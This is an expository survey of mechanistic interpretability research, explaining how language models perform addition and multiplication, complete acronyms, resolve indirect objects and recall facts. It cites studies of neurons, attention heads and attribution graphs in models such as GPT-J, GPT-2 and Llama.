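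### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

Nikankin and colleagues tested only bare sums, and a model might have separate heuristics for other settings. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer, then selected those that ranked highly in all three. Accuracy collapsed quickly as they removed these shared neurons. Keeping only a few hundred of them per layer, with the attention heads and earlier layers intact, preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction.

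Even so, accuracy depends heavily on the format. Llama3-8B solves 97% of multiplications when they appear as code, 75% as bare symbols and 65% as word problems. To repair such failures, Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model got right as code or in words but wrong in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

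Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures arise because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a different circuit for each format. The repair supports a weaker claim, that the formats share a way of writing answers. Neurons in the later layers write the answer into the residual stream, so copying their activity from a successful run may just supply the answer. The model could still compute that answer differently in each format.

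The neurons' roles are also less stable than their locations. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons belonged to exactly the same heuristic families in all three formats, though many of the others kept some of theirs.

### Comparing quantities

Belinkov suggested in the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (2025) that bags of heuristics may describe language models far beyond arithmetic. In a task close to arithmetic, comparing quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, Sasaki and colleagues found that models rely on which numeral is larger and which unit is larger.

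On a logarithmic scale, the correct rule for comparing two measurements is to add the difference between their numerals to the difference between their units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals differ by log 110 − log 1.2, or 1.96, and the units differ by −2. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

Sasaki and colleagues then tested whether the models compute with these differences. In Qwen3-4B-Base, they found parts of the activity that track the numeral difference and the unit difference, and replaced them with values from other prompts. This changed the model's choices as predicted more often than replacing the parts that track the two lengths converted to a common scale.

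This experiment identifies the quantities the model uses but does not show that it uses them crudely, since a model that added the two differences exactly would respond in the same way and always be right. The evidence for a heuristic still comes from the model's preferences between nearly equal lengths. There, the two crude cues accounted for 76% of the variation, while a linear formula using the exact sizes of the two differences accounted for only 6%, so the model appears to make little use of how much larger one numeral or unit is than the other.

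### Digits inside single tokens

Nikankin and colleagues might have found heuristics only because each number was a single token, which hides the digits that column subtraction needs. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found in *Modular Arithmetic* that models partly recover the digits anyway. They searched Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B for neurons that respond to the digits in one position, such as the 7 and the 1 in the units place of 347 + 231. They then replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on a different sum.

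For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units neurons handle only the units, copying their activity from the second sum into the first should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps between addition problems produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates in Llama 3 70B were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Gemma 2 9B, which has a separate token for each digit, also showed separate pathways for each digit position.

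Baeumel and colleagues take this as evidence of a structured process that goes beyond heuristics. They and Nikankin and colleagues may partly be describing the same neurons in different terms. A neuron for results with 5 in the tens place would be a digit-pattern heuristic to Nikankin and colleagues and part of the tens circuit to Baeumel and colleagues. Still, the swaps can change one digit and leave the others alone, which shows more organisation than a loose collection of rules would suggest.

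But the main experiments left out every sum that involves a carry. Without carries, adding two three-digit numbers is three separate single-digit sums, and a model can get all of them right without being able to carry a 1 from one column to the next. Baeumel and colleagues report the same mechanisms in a supplementary test with carries, but they ran it only on Llama 3 8B. The main experiments would also have excluded 226 − 68, which requires borrowing twice.

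These arithmetic experiments also all stop at answers of about 1,000 and study only answers that the model writes immediately. A model that writes out its working can do a long subtraction one column at a time, so it only has to solve very short problems reliably. Without written working, it would have to allow for any borrowing before writing the first digits of 4,812,226 − 1,930,068, and a neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with that.

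## Arithmetic in language models as rotation on number circles

Nikankin and colleagues examined neurons and found narrow rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers and concluded that the models add by rotation, much as the small modular addition networks do. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, both of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, and Llama-3.1-8B.

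Their problems were sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, compared with 23% of the additions in Nikankin and colleagues' tests. The numbers were smaller than in those tests, and the prompt included an instruction to output only a number, which helped a lot.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded GPT-J's activity on each whole number after the first layer. Parts of the activity repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and another part grew roughly in proportion to the number. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so they fitted the activity with

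helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets hold nine quantities, one for the line and two for each circle, and the matrix C maps them into the residual stream. The researchers included the period of 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people write numbers in base ten.

Adding two numbers on a helix means adding their angles on every circle and their distances along the line. For 6 + 8, the angles in degrees are:

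| Period | 6 | 8 | 14 | 24 | 114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 72 | 216 | 288 | 288 | 288 |
| 10 | 216 | 288 | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| 100 | 21.6 | 28.8 | 50.4 | 86.4 | 50.4 |

In each row, the angles of 6 and 8 add up to the angle of 14 once full turns are removed. The last two columns show which wrong answers are nearby. Only the largest circle and the line separate 14 from 24, and no circle separates 14 from 114.

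To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched activity at the token for a from one problem into another and measured how much the logit of the first problem's answer rose. They then patched in the helix's approximation of that activity. One baseline kept the same number of dimensions but chose those along which the activity varied most (principal component analysis, or PCA), and another fitted a polynomial. The best scores across layers were:

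| Task | Full activity | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers about 86% of the full effect and PCA about 73%. The shape matters, because a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no such effect. Removing the helix's dimensions also does about as much damage as removing the layer's whole activity at that token. But PCA beats the helix on the last three tasks, so GPT-J must use other features of numbers there. The helix also covers a limited range. GPT-J's main direction of variation jumps at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently, and the tests don't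 cover problems like 226 − 68.

### Building the sum in GPT-J

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix of a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' total effect.

There is good evidence that the model computes a helix for a + b as an intermediate result. At some layers, this nine-term helix reproduces the effect of the final token's activations better than a 27-dimensional PCA does. Between layers 14 and 18, the MLP outputs match the helix more and more closely, and they affect the answer mostly through later layers.

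The evidence for how the MLPs produce the helix of a + b is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of the most influential 1% of neurons as sums of waves in a, b and a + b, plus linear terms. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas kept roughly 75% of the performance. They suspect that the neurons carry out the trigonometric identities of the Clock, but they could not isolate that computation. A method more like the Pizza could also produce the helix, so they have mainly shown that the model represents the sum on circles.

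GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% are 10 too low and 28% are 10 too high. The researchers attribute these errors to the final step, where the logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the model also gives 24 a high logit when the answer is 14. The errors don't seem to come from failed carrying, since answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits required a carry.

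Language models may represent numbers on circles rather than just a line because circles tolerate imprecision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers along it. The line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but this method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets over 80%. The numbers 57 and 58 are close together on a line but on opposite sides of the circle of period 2.

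### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14 with the circles it uses for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 to February. The model also represents the months on a circle of twelve, but it doesn't answer by moving six steps round that circle.

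Llama's errors are evidence against rotation by months, which would make passing December no harder than any other step. With offsets of up to 24 months, Llama answers every question correctly when the sum stays within 12, but only 55% when it goes past 12. The timing does not fit rotation either, because researchers can change the answer by intervening after layer 18, but a circle of answer months does not reliably appear at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

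Feucht and colleagues ran a more direct test. For each task (months, weekdays, hours and plain sums), they searched for a few directions in the residual stream that carry the result, then swapped the activity along those directions between tasks. Patching from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce February. Such patches produced the predicted month about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. The success rate at layer 18 was at least 40% for months, weekdays and hours.

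Patching in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a plain sum, made the model write 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers after patching, so the model had not yet reduced them to a month. Sometimes it wrote 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this is because the model never needs the hundreds place for months. The periods they found were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on each of these circles.

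The patch also helps explain the model's mistakes. When Llama gave the wrong month, as for "twenty months after October", patching recovered the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study the conversion. Accuracy is 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 13 to 24, and 31% for sums from 25 to 36, which looks more like a partly learned table than a rule for subtracting 12. The model is also bad at explicit questions about addition modulo 12.

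Most of the addition at layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24% on plain sums and from 81% to 37% on month problems with offsets up to 12. When the researchers removed all the other neurons in that MLP, accuracy was still 86% on plain sums and 78% on months. Of the 28 neurons, 16 met the threshold for months and 15 for weekdays.

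Each neuron belongs to a group with one period. For "four hours after 18:00", each period-5 neuron adds an arrow in the plane of the period-5 circle, and the combined arrow points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The other groups do the same for their own periods. The two period-2 neurons respond to whether the sum of the two numbers is odd or even, and removing only these two neurons shifted probability towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

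Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two factors, which probably helps with the arithmetic. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor depends mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the offset. In one neuron, for example, the first factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the offset leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. But this split appears only in the calendar and clock tasks, and in plain sums both factors depend on both numbers.

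Some of the evidence is less clear. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circular signal ten times its normal size to steer answers using circles found in plain sums, and even then steering largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". They take this as a sign that these features alone may not fully override later computation. For weekdays, the patched sums came out 4 too high, as if Monday were 5, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

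A shared mechanism also doesn't guarantee good answers. Llama's accuracy on months was 81% with the standard question but 19% with a question about when a pregnant woman would give birth. Removing the 28 neurons reduced the latter figure to 13%, so they still contributed. The results cover only one model and questions that count forwards.

### Longer numbers

The reuse of one mechanism for months, hours and plain sums is weak evidence that it works on longer numbers. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, fine-tuned six small models to add numbers up to a fixed length and then tested them on longer ones. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on up to 15 digits, scored 94% within that range and 0.1% on numbers one or two digits longer. Lucie-7B, trained on up to 30 digits, scored 99% within its range, 14% with one or two extra digits, and 2% with three or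 four.

Barman and colleagues also gave Llama-3.2-1B circular number features and trained it to represent properties such as digit position and carries. A probe could then read the last digit of the sum from the model's activity 85% of the time, up from 13%. Accuracy rose to 27% on numbers one or two digits longer, but was still only 0.1% on numbers three or four digits longer. So a model can represent part of the answer on a circle without a procedure that extends to longer sums.

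Labeling each digit with its column helped more. With these labels, Qwen3-0.6B trained on numbers of up to 20 digits scored 34% on numbers three or four digits longer, compared with zero for ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the failure therefore comes from lining up the digits rather than adding them.

Writing out the steps doesn't remove the problem either. Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to show every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers. Even at five digits, only 24 of its 90 correct answers came with a correct set of steps.

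Carrying may be another weak point. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models track a graded "carry potential" for each column and round it down to get the carry. The potential is a tenth of the digit sum one place to the right, plus a hundredth of the digit sum two places to the right, and so on. In 447 + 552, the hundreds column has a carry potential of 9/10 + 9/100 = 0.99. The correct carry is 0, but a little noise could push the value past 1 and make the answer 1,099. In 412 + 531, the potential is only 0.43, so the same noise would not change the carry.

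As this predicts, errors in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B clustered where the carry potential was close to a whole number. The sum 447 + 552 is easy to add by columns because nothing carries. A model that tends to get it wrong is probably estimating the carry from the digits to the right, without working through them one at a time.

### Multiplication

The carry account does not fully apply to multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications and found no similar concentration of errors. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1%. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, against about 44% expected by chance. In the highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one.

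A model would produce the tens-digit pattern if it kept a digit's position on a circle of 2 but lost its position on a circle of 5, since the two positions together determine the digit. But separate heuristics for odd and even digits would produce the same errors, and Bolton and colleagues did not examine the model's internals. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, which got fewer than 30% of the problems right.

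Multiplication also looks different inside the model. In Gemma4-12B, Juan and colleagues found signs of the product's approximate size before a probe could identify the exact product. The directions that controlled the answer changed from layer to layer, and their effects were weaker and more spread out than those for addition and subtraction.

### Where the circles come from

Periodic patterns in a model's number representations do not show that the model can use them. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined, in older word embeddings, and even in how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM (an older type of network) had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text. But a linear probe for last digits did no better than chance on the LSTM's representations, because other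 variation between numbers obscured the pattern. On the transformer's, it scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Whether a model formed usable circles depended on the training data, the architecture and the optimiser (the method that updates the weights). When the researchers swapped the number sequences between texts, so that numbers no longer matched the words around them, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29, although the periodic patterns remained.

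Tokenisation mattered most when models learned only addition. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with one token for each number up to 999. In nine-digit addition, each answer token is the sum of two input tokens and any carry, modulo 1,000, so the model has to solve modular problems. The models developed usable circles with both optimisers. When the numbers fit in one token, the sum never wraps around. The representations then varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights, and with one optimiser the model generalised from one set of starting weights but not from another.

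The number system also affected the periods. Training on base-15 addition produced periods of 3, 5 and 15 that probes could use, while training on base 16 produced none. The circles in language models therefore depend partly on how people write numbers and how tokenisers split them, so a finding about one model may not hold for another.

### Heuristics as parts of a rotation

The rotation and bag-of-heuristics views of how language models add, which *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents as opposed, conflict less than they seem to, because a neuron that helps build a rotation can be mistaken for a last-digit heuristic. If the neuron's activity follows a wave of period 10 that peaks when the result ends in 8, Nikankin and colleagues' program would record a perfect match with a modulo rule but would not detect that the neuron is also fairly active when the result ends in 7 or 9.

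The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B support this reading most directly. One of them responds when the starting hour is divisible by 5 and the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Its output and those of the other period-5 neurons add up to a point on a circle, though on its own it would look like a narrow rule. The order of the layers also fits this reading. Nikankin and colleagues' neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24 of Llama3-8B, and in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B the sum is already present after layer 18, so the later neurons may be converting a completed sum into the right token.

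Other observations are harder to explain this way. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65 and 265, so a neuron that fires only between 150 and 180 needs the helix's linear part, a longer period or a different mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons that respond when the two numbers are equal, but Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for neuron inputs has no term for equality. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the helix of a + b fits Llama-3.1-8B less well than GPT-J, and that some of the Llama neurons Nikankin and colleagues found look unlike GPT-J's. They think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

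Gemma4-12B is the clearest exception, as it depends much less on circles. Juan and colleagues could steer Llama-3.1-8B to a chosen number through its circular features in 52% of attempts, but in Gemma the rate was about 5%, close to chance. Gemma does reuse number representations across addition and subtraction, since directions learned on one kept about 77% of their effect on the other.

Removing neurons could help show whether Llama's neurons are parts of a rotation or standalone rules. If a neuron that peaks on results ending in 8 is part of a rotation, its contribution should be strongly negative for results ending in 3, which are on the opposite side of the circle. Removing it should then reduce accuracy more on those results than on results ending in 0 or 1, which lie between the two. If the neuron is a standalone rule for "ends in 8", there is no reason to expect this difference.

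For small sums in GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence suggests that the rotation and heuristic accounts describe the same mechanism at two levels, although researchers only partly understand how the models combine the two numbers. The accounts predict different results when familiar sums appear in unfamiliar settings. A shared rotation should carry over to any question the model turns into a sum, as it does for months and hours, but separate heuristics might not.

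Neither account gives much reason to expect success on longer numbers. Barman and colleagues illustrate the problem with the philosopher Saul Kripke's invented operation "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Sums of numbers below 57 therefore cannot show which operation is being used. Circles whose periods all divide 100 have a similar limit. Without the line or another mechanism, they give the same answer for 60 + 54 as for 6 + 8.

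## How models complete acronyms

To complete an acronym, a model mostly has to find the right letter in the prompt and copy it, whereas to add two numbers it has to produce something that isn't in the prompt. A program of a few lines could complete an acronym by going to the next word of the title, taking its first letter and writing it down. Researchers have found a mechanism for this task in GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It looks more like such a program than any mechanism found for arithmetic in language models does.

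### Eight attention heads in GPT-2

In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) tested GPT-2 on 800 prompts such as "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", where the next letter should be L. They combined random nouns because GPT-2 may have memorised familiar acronyms such as CPU, but is very unlikely to have seen "Cane Knee Lender" abbreviated. On average, the logit of the right letter was 2.22 higher than that of the most likely wrong letter, a gap that makes the right letter about nine times as probable (e^2.22 ≈ 9.2).

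To find the components responsible, the researchers corrupted the prompts in three ways and patched activity from the corrupted runs into the original ones.

| Corrupted part | Prompt for the third letter | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| None | The Cane Knee Lender (CK | – |
| Current word | The Cane Knee Tandem (CK | Largest drop, mostly through four heads |
| Earlier words | The Ego Icy Lender (CK | Small drop, spread over many heads |
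| Earlier letters | The Cane Knee Lender (BJ | Considerable drop |

Every noun in these prompts consists of two tokens, the capital letter and the rest, so "Lender" becomes "L" and "ender". In the early layers, the information about the initial stays at the "L" token. From about layer 8, attention heads copy it to the last letter written, here K, where the model predicts the next one. Four heads, which García-Carrasco and colleagues call letter movers, do most of the copying. The MLPs, which do most of the computation in arithmetic, did not matter for this task.

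Another four heads pass along information about the earlier words. When the researchers kept only these eight of GPT-2's 144 heads and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, the model did as well as before or slightly better.

A head's weights separate into a part that determines where it looks and a part that determines what it writes. If a head looked only at a token with vector e, it would change the logits by

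e · W_V · W_O · W_U

where W_V and W_O are the head's own weights and W_U converts the residual stream into logits. The researchers computed this for every capital letter and added up the results for the four letter movers. A letter at the start of a word raised the logit of the same letter inside an acronym, which GPT-2 treats as a different token. In the main letter mover alone, the pattern was faint. The calculation uses no prompts, so it covers letters that the test data left out.

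The model can't have memorised the acronyms, because the titles were invented, but these weights amount to a memorised table with 26 entries, one for each letter. A general algorithm can include such a table, just as column addition includes memorised single-digit sums.

### How the heads find the right word

For the second and third letters, the letter movers rely mainly on the previous letter of the acronym. Changing "(CK" to "(BJ" did more damage than changing the earlier words, so the model apparently matches the K to "Knee" and attends to the next word. If so, a title with repeated initials, such as "Cane Crab Lender", should be harder to complete, because the last C in "(CC" matches two words.

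The first letter has no letter before it, so the heads must use some other way to identify the first word. They don't seem to rely much on positional embeddings, the vectors that GPT-2 adds to each token to mark its place in the text. When the researchers swapped these vectors between the first and third initials, the letter movers still attended to almost the same places.

Most of the information about position comes from the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In "The Cane Knee Lender", the initials C, K and L are the third, fifth and seventh tokens, counting the marker that opens every text. If an early head spreads its attention evenly, it gives the marker 1/3 of its attention at C, 1/5 at K and 1/7 at L. Later heads can use these differences to tell the initials apart.

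García-Carrasco and colleagues tested this by swapping the first and third initials' attention to the opening marker, along with their positional embeddings. This shifted the main letter mover's preference from the first word to the third. Swaps between neighbouring words had almost no effect, so the signal seems coarse. It also reflects distance from the start of the text, not the title. All the prompts began with "The" followed by the title, so a title in the middle of a paragraph would be a harder test.

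### The "DAG" trace

Ameisen and colleagues studied the same task in their 18-layer research model, which completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". This model has a single token for DAG, so it has to output all three letters at once.

The attribution graph shows three main paths, one from each remaining word. Features for "Digital" feed features that promote a D in the right place, and features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. These letter features then feed "say DA_" and "say DAG" features. When the researchers reversed a word's features, the features for its first letter became weaker. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" features, which is consistent with the graph.

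The last stage looks less general than GPT-2's letter movers. A model that writes one letter at a time needs only 26 outputs, but one that writes three at once needs a separate output for every three-letter combination in its vocabulary. A "say DAG" feature doesn't help with other acronyms. The title is fictional, but DAG is a common abbreviation in computing, so this example is weaker evidence against memorisation than "CKL".

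The two methods also reveal different parts of the mechanism. Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so this one shows how the model combines the letters but not why it attended to "Digital" first. "National" has little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention. That would fit GPT-2, where the letter already written helps determine where the letter movers attend. The MLPs may have contributed little in the GPT-2 experiment because each initial was already a separate token. A model that receives "Digital" as a whole word needs to have learned that it starts with D.

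Together, the two studies suggest that models complete acronyms by using a fairly general procedure, based on position, to find the next word and memorised letter associations to supply its initial.

### Why A and S go wrong

A model that uses a separate association for each letter can fail on some letters and not others, as GPT-2 does. In a follow-up study, *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) used nouns that are single tokens, so the initials were no longer visible as separate tokens. Patching for the third letter again identified three of the four letter movers, which is evidence that the circuit works beyond the original format.

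The researchers then searched for inputs on which GPT-2 fails. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusted the third word to make the right letter less likely, until the model chose a wrong one. Among 1,000 failures, words starting with A were overrepresented about sixfold and words starting with S about threefold. The letter mover that contributed most to these errors promoted the letter Q.

The description "copies the initial of the next word" gives no reason to expect this. The search looked only for failures, so it doesn't show how often GPT-2 gets A and S wrong in ordinary use. It also doesn't explain why the head favours Q.

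Researchers' labels for heads are approximate in other circuits too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in the small model Pythia-160M that earlier work had labelled a "previous-token head". On 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. They also tested whether heads with the same label are interchangeable, by swapping their weights and measuring how much the model's output changed. For the acronym circuit, the published groups scored 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.18 for random groups. The labels therefore capture some real similarity between heads, but the best of several groupings by an AI system scored higher, at 0.30.

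### When both names appear twice

The GPT-2 circuit that Miller and colleagues re-tested also works by copying. It completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues described it in 2023 as a three-step algorithm that finds all the names, discards any that appear twice, and writes the one left. Some heads detect the second "John", inhibition heads steer attention away from John, and "name movers" copy the remaining name, much as letter movers copy a letter.

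*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) adds the sentence "Mary was happy" after the mention of the store, so that both names appear twice. The algorithm should then discard both names, but GPT-2 still favours Mary over John about 89% of the time. In a third version, Mary appears three times. The table shows by how much Mary's logit exceeds John's.

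| Prompt | Full GPT-2 | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Both twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The published circuit outperforms the full model on the new prompts because of how researchers ablate everything outside it. The ablation disconnects the repetition-detecting heads from every name except the second "John". The circuit can't detect that Mary is repeated too, so it always steers its prediction away from John.

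Nainani and colleagues then restored the paths from the repeated "Mary", which added 10 connections to the original 110 for the second version and 20 for the third. This brought the circuit much closer to the full model. They didn't need any new heads, since the original 26 did the same jobs on all three kinds of prompt.

So GPT-2 used the same components on new prompts, but it didn't follow the algorithm that was meant to summarise them. When both names are repeated, the inhibition heads receive signals against both, and other cues, such as word order, help decide between them. GPT-2 does better when Mary's name comes first, and one early head responds mainly to whichever name came first. Using word order is a heuristic, because the order of the names doesn't affect who receives the drink.

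The circuit is incomplete even on the original kind of prompt. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-2 choose between the two names on 100,000 prompts, and it chose the wrong one on 884. With the rest of the model set to average activity, the published circuit and three circuits found by algorithms agreed with GPT-2 on at least 97% of the prompts it got right, but they reproduced only 11 to 42% of its errors.

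Adding 63 more combinations of head and token position to the published circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14% to 75% and made it almost no worse on the other prompts. Zhang and colleagues then used the larger circuit to trace what the original had missed in 137 errors. In 107 of them, the circuit switched to the right name when the added heads received information about the word "snack" instead of the original object, such as "bone". The three-step algorithm is still a good summary of how GPT-2 gets these prompts right, but it has no role for the object, so it can't explain why GPT-2 picks the wrong person in the example with Sara's bone.

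### Copying in newer models

There seems to be no published head-by-head analysis of acronyms in a newer model. The closest replication is an attribution graph for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024, made with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool from Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025). *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) lists it among 15 hand-labelled graphs. The prompt is "The International Advanced Security Group (IAS", and the model continues with "G". Like the "DAG" trace, the graph covers only one prompt and has a blind spot for attention.

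A related task gives better evidence that newer models can copy by a general rule. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave three models example groups of three arbitrary tokens and had them complete a new group. The third token always repeated the first or always repeated the second. In all three models, one set of attention heads carries the rule and a later set retrieves the token to copy.

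Wessel patched the activity of the rule-carrying heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with only one. In Llama 3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on the "repeat the first" rule from 60% to 83%, whether or not the two prompts had any tokens in common. The heads therefore carried the rule separately from the tokens it applied to. In Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 3-4B, patching from a prompt with different tokens gave only 69% and 52% of the improvement, so their rule-carrying heads also seem to carry information about particular tokens.

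## How models recall facts

GPT-2 can complete an acronym because the letters it needs are already in the prompt. But no rule could derive "Italy" from the words "The Colosseum is in the country of", so a model has to memorise that fact. To recall it, the model also has to recognise the subject, identify which property of the subject is needed and select the right answer. It could carry out these steps in the same way for every fact, so if any part of recall is general, it should be one of them.

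### From the subject to the answer

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) traces the usual account of recall to two earlier papers. Meng and colleagues (2022) found that early MLP layers enrich the subject: they look up what the model knows about the Colosseum and add it to the stream at the subject's last token. A transformer's early tokens can't depend on later ones, so this happens before the model reaches "country of". Geva and colleagues (2023) suggested that information about the relation, here "country of", then moves to the final token, and that attention heads then extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject.

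*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the order of these steps in four open models. In one experiment, Agarwal copied the final token's activity from a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France. The model should then answer "French" if the activity carries only the relation, and "Japanese" if it carries the finished answer. At the best middle layer in each model, these patches transferred only the relation in 79 to 86% of cases and the finished answer in at most 11%. Patches at the final token began to change the country 10 to 16 layers later than they began to change the relation. The country was available much earlier at its own token, where patching worked in 90 to 100% of cases.

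So the models can represent the relation "language of" separately from any country and reuse it for new ones. But the evidence comes from short fill-in-the-blank prompts, and some of them tested plurals or past tenses, which partly follow grammatical rules.

### Four contributions to "Italy"

Chughtai and colleagues looked more closely at the extraction step, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They split each attention head's effect on the logits by the token it came from, and found that the model uses four mechanisms on the Colosseum prompt.

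| Component | Main source | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "Colosseum" | Italy, Rome and other facts about the building |
| Relation heads | "country of" | Italy, Spain and other countries |
| Mixed heads | both | many countries, with extra weight on Italy |
| MLPs | the final token | many countries |

None of these components has to determine the answer alone. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 2 to those of Italy and Spain. Italy then gets 4 in total, while Rome and Spain get 2 each, so Italy is about seven times as probable as either. Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern the additive motif. Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar when it adds 36 and 59, combining the sum's approximate size with its last digit.

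The subject heads do much the same thing whatever the question is. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". The relation heads likewise depend little on the subject. Replacing the activity of the top few relation heads with their activity on prompts about other subjects did not reduce performance on average, although preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

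Each contribution is therefore a heuristic, and the model recalls a fact by adding a few of them together. This method is still quite general, because the same relation heads serve every subject and a subject head can serve any subject that earlier layers have enriched. It should be weakest on questions where several answers are connected with the subject and are the right kind of thing. Ulm, Zurich and Princeton are all cities connected with Albert Einstein, so adding "cities" to "facts about Einstein" would not determine where he was born. A model needs some component that responds to the combination of subject and relation. Chughtai and colleagues found candidates, since some subject heads shift their attention depending on the relation, and information about the subject also reaches the relation's tokens, where mixed heads can pick it up.

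Ameisen and colleagues later found the same parallel structure with an attribution graph. Their 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other runs from features for Jordan and other celebrities to basketball features, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". When they suppressed the features at the start of either path, the logit for "basketball" fell sharply but the other path changed much less. The graph is less clear about how the model recognises Jordan. The researchers had to group a feature for the name with features for other celebrities and features with unrelated meanings, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

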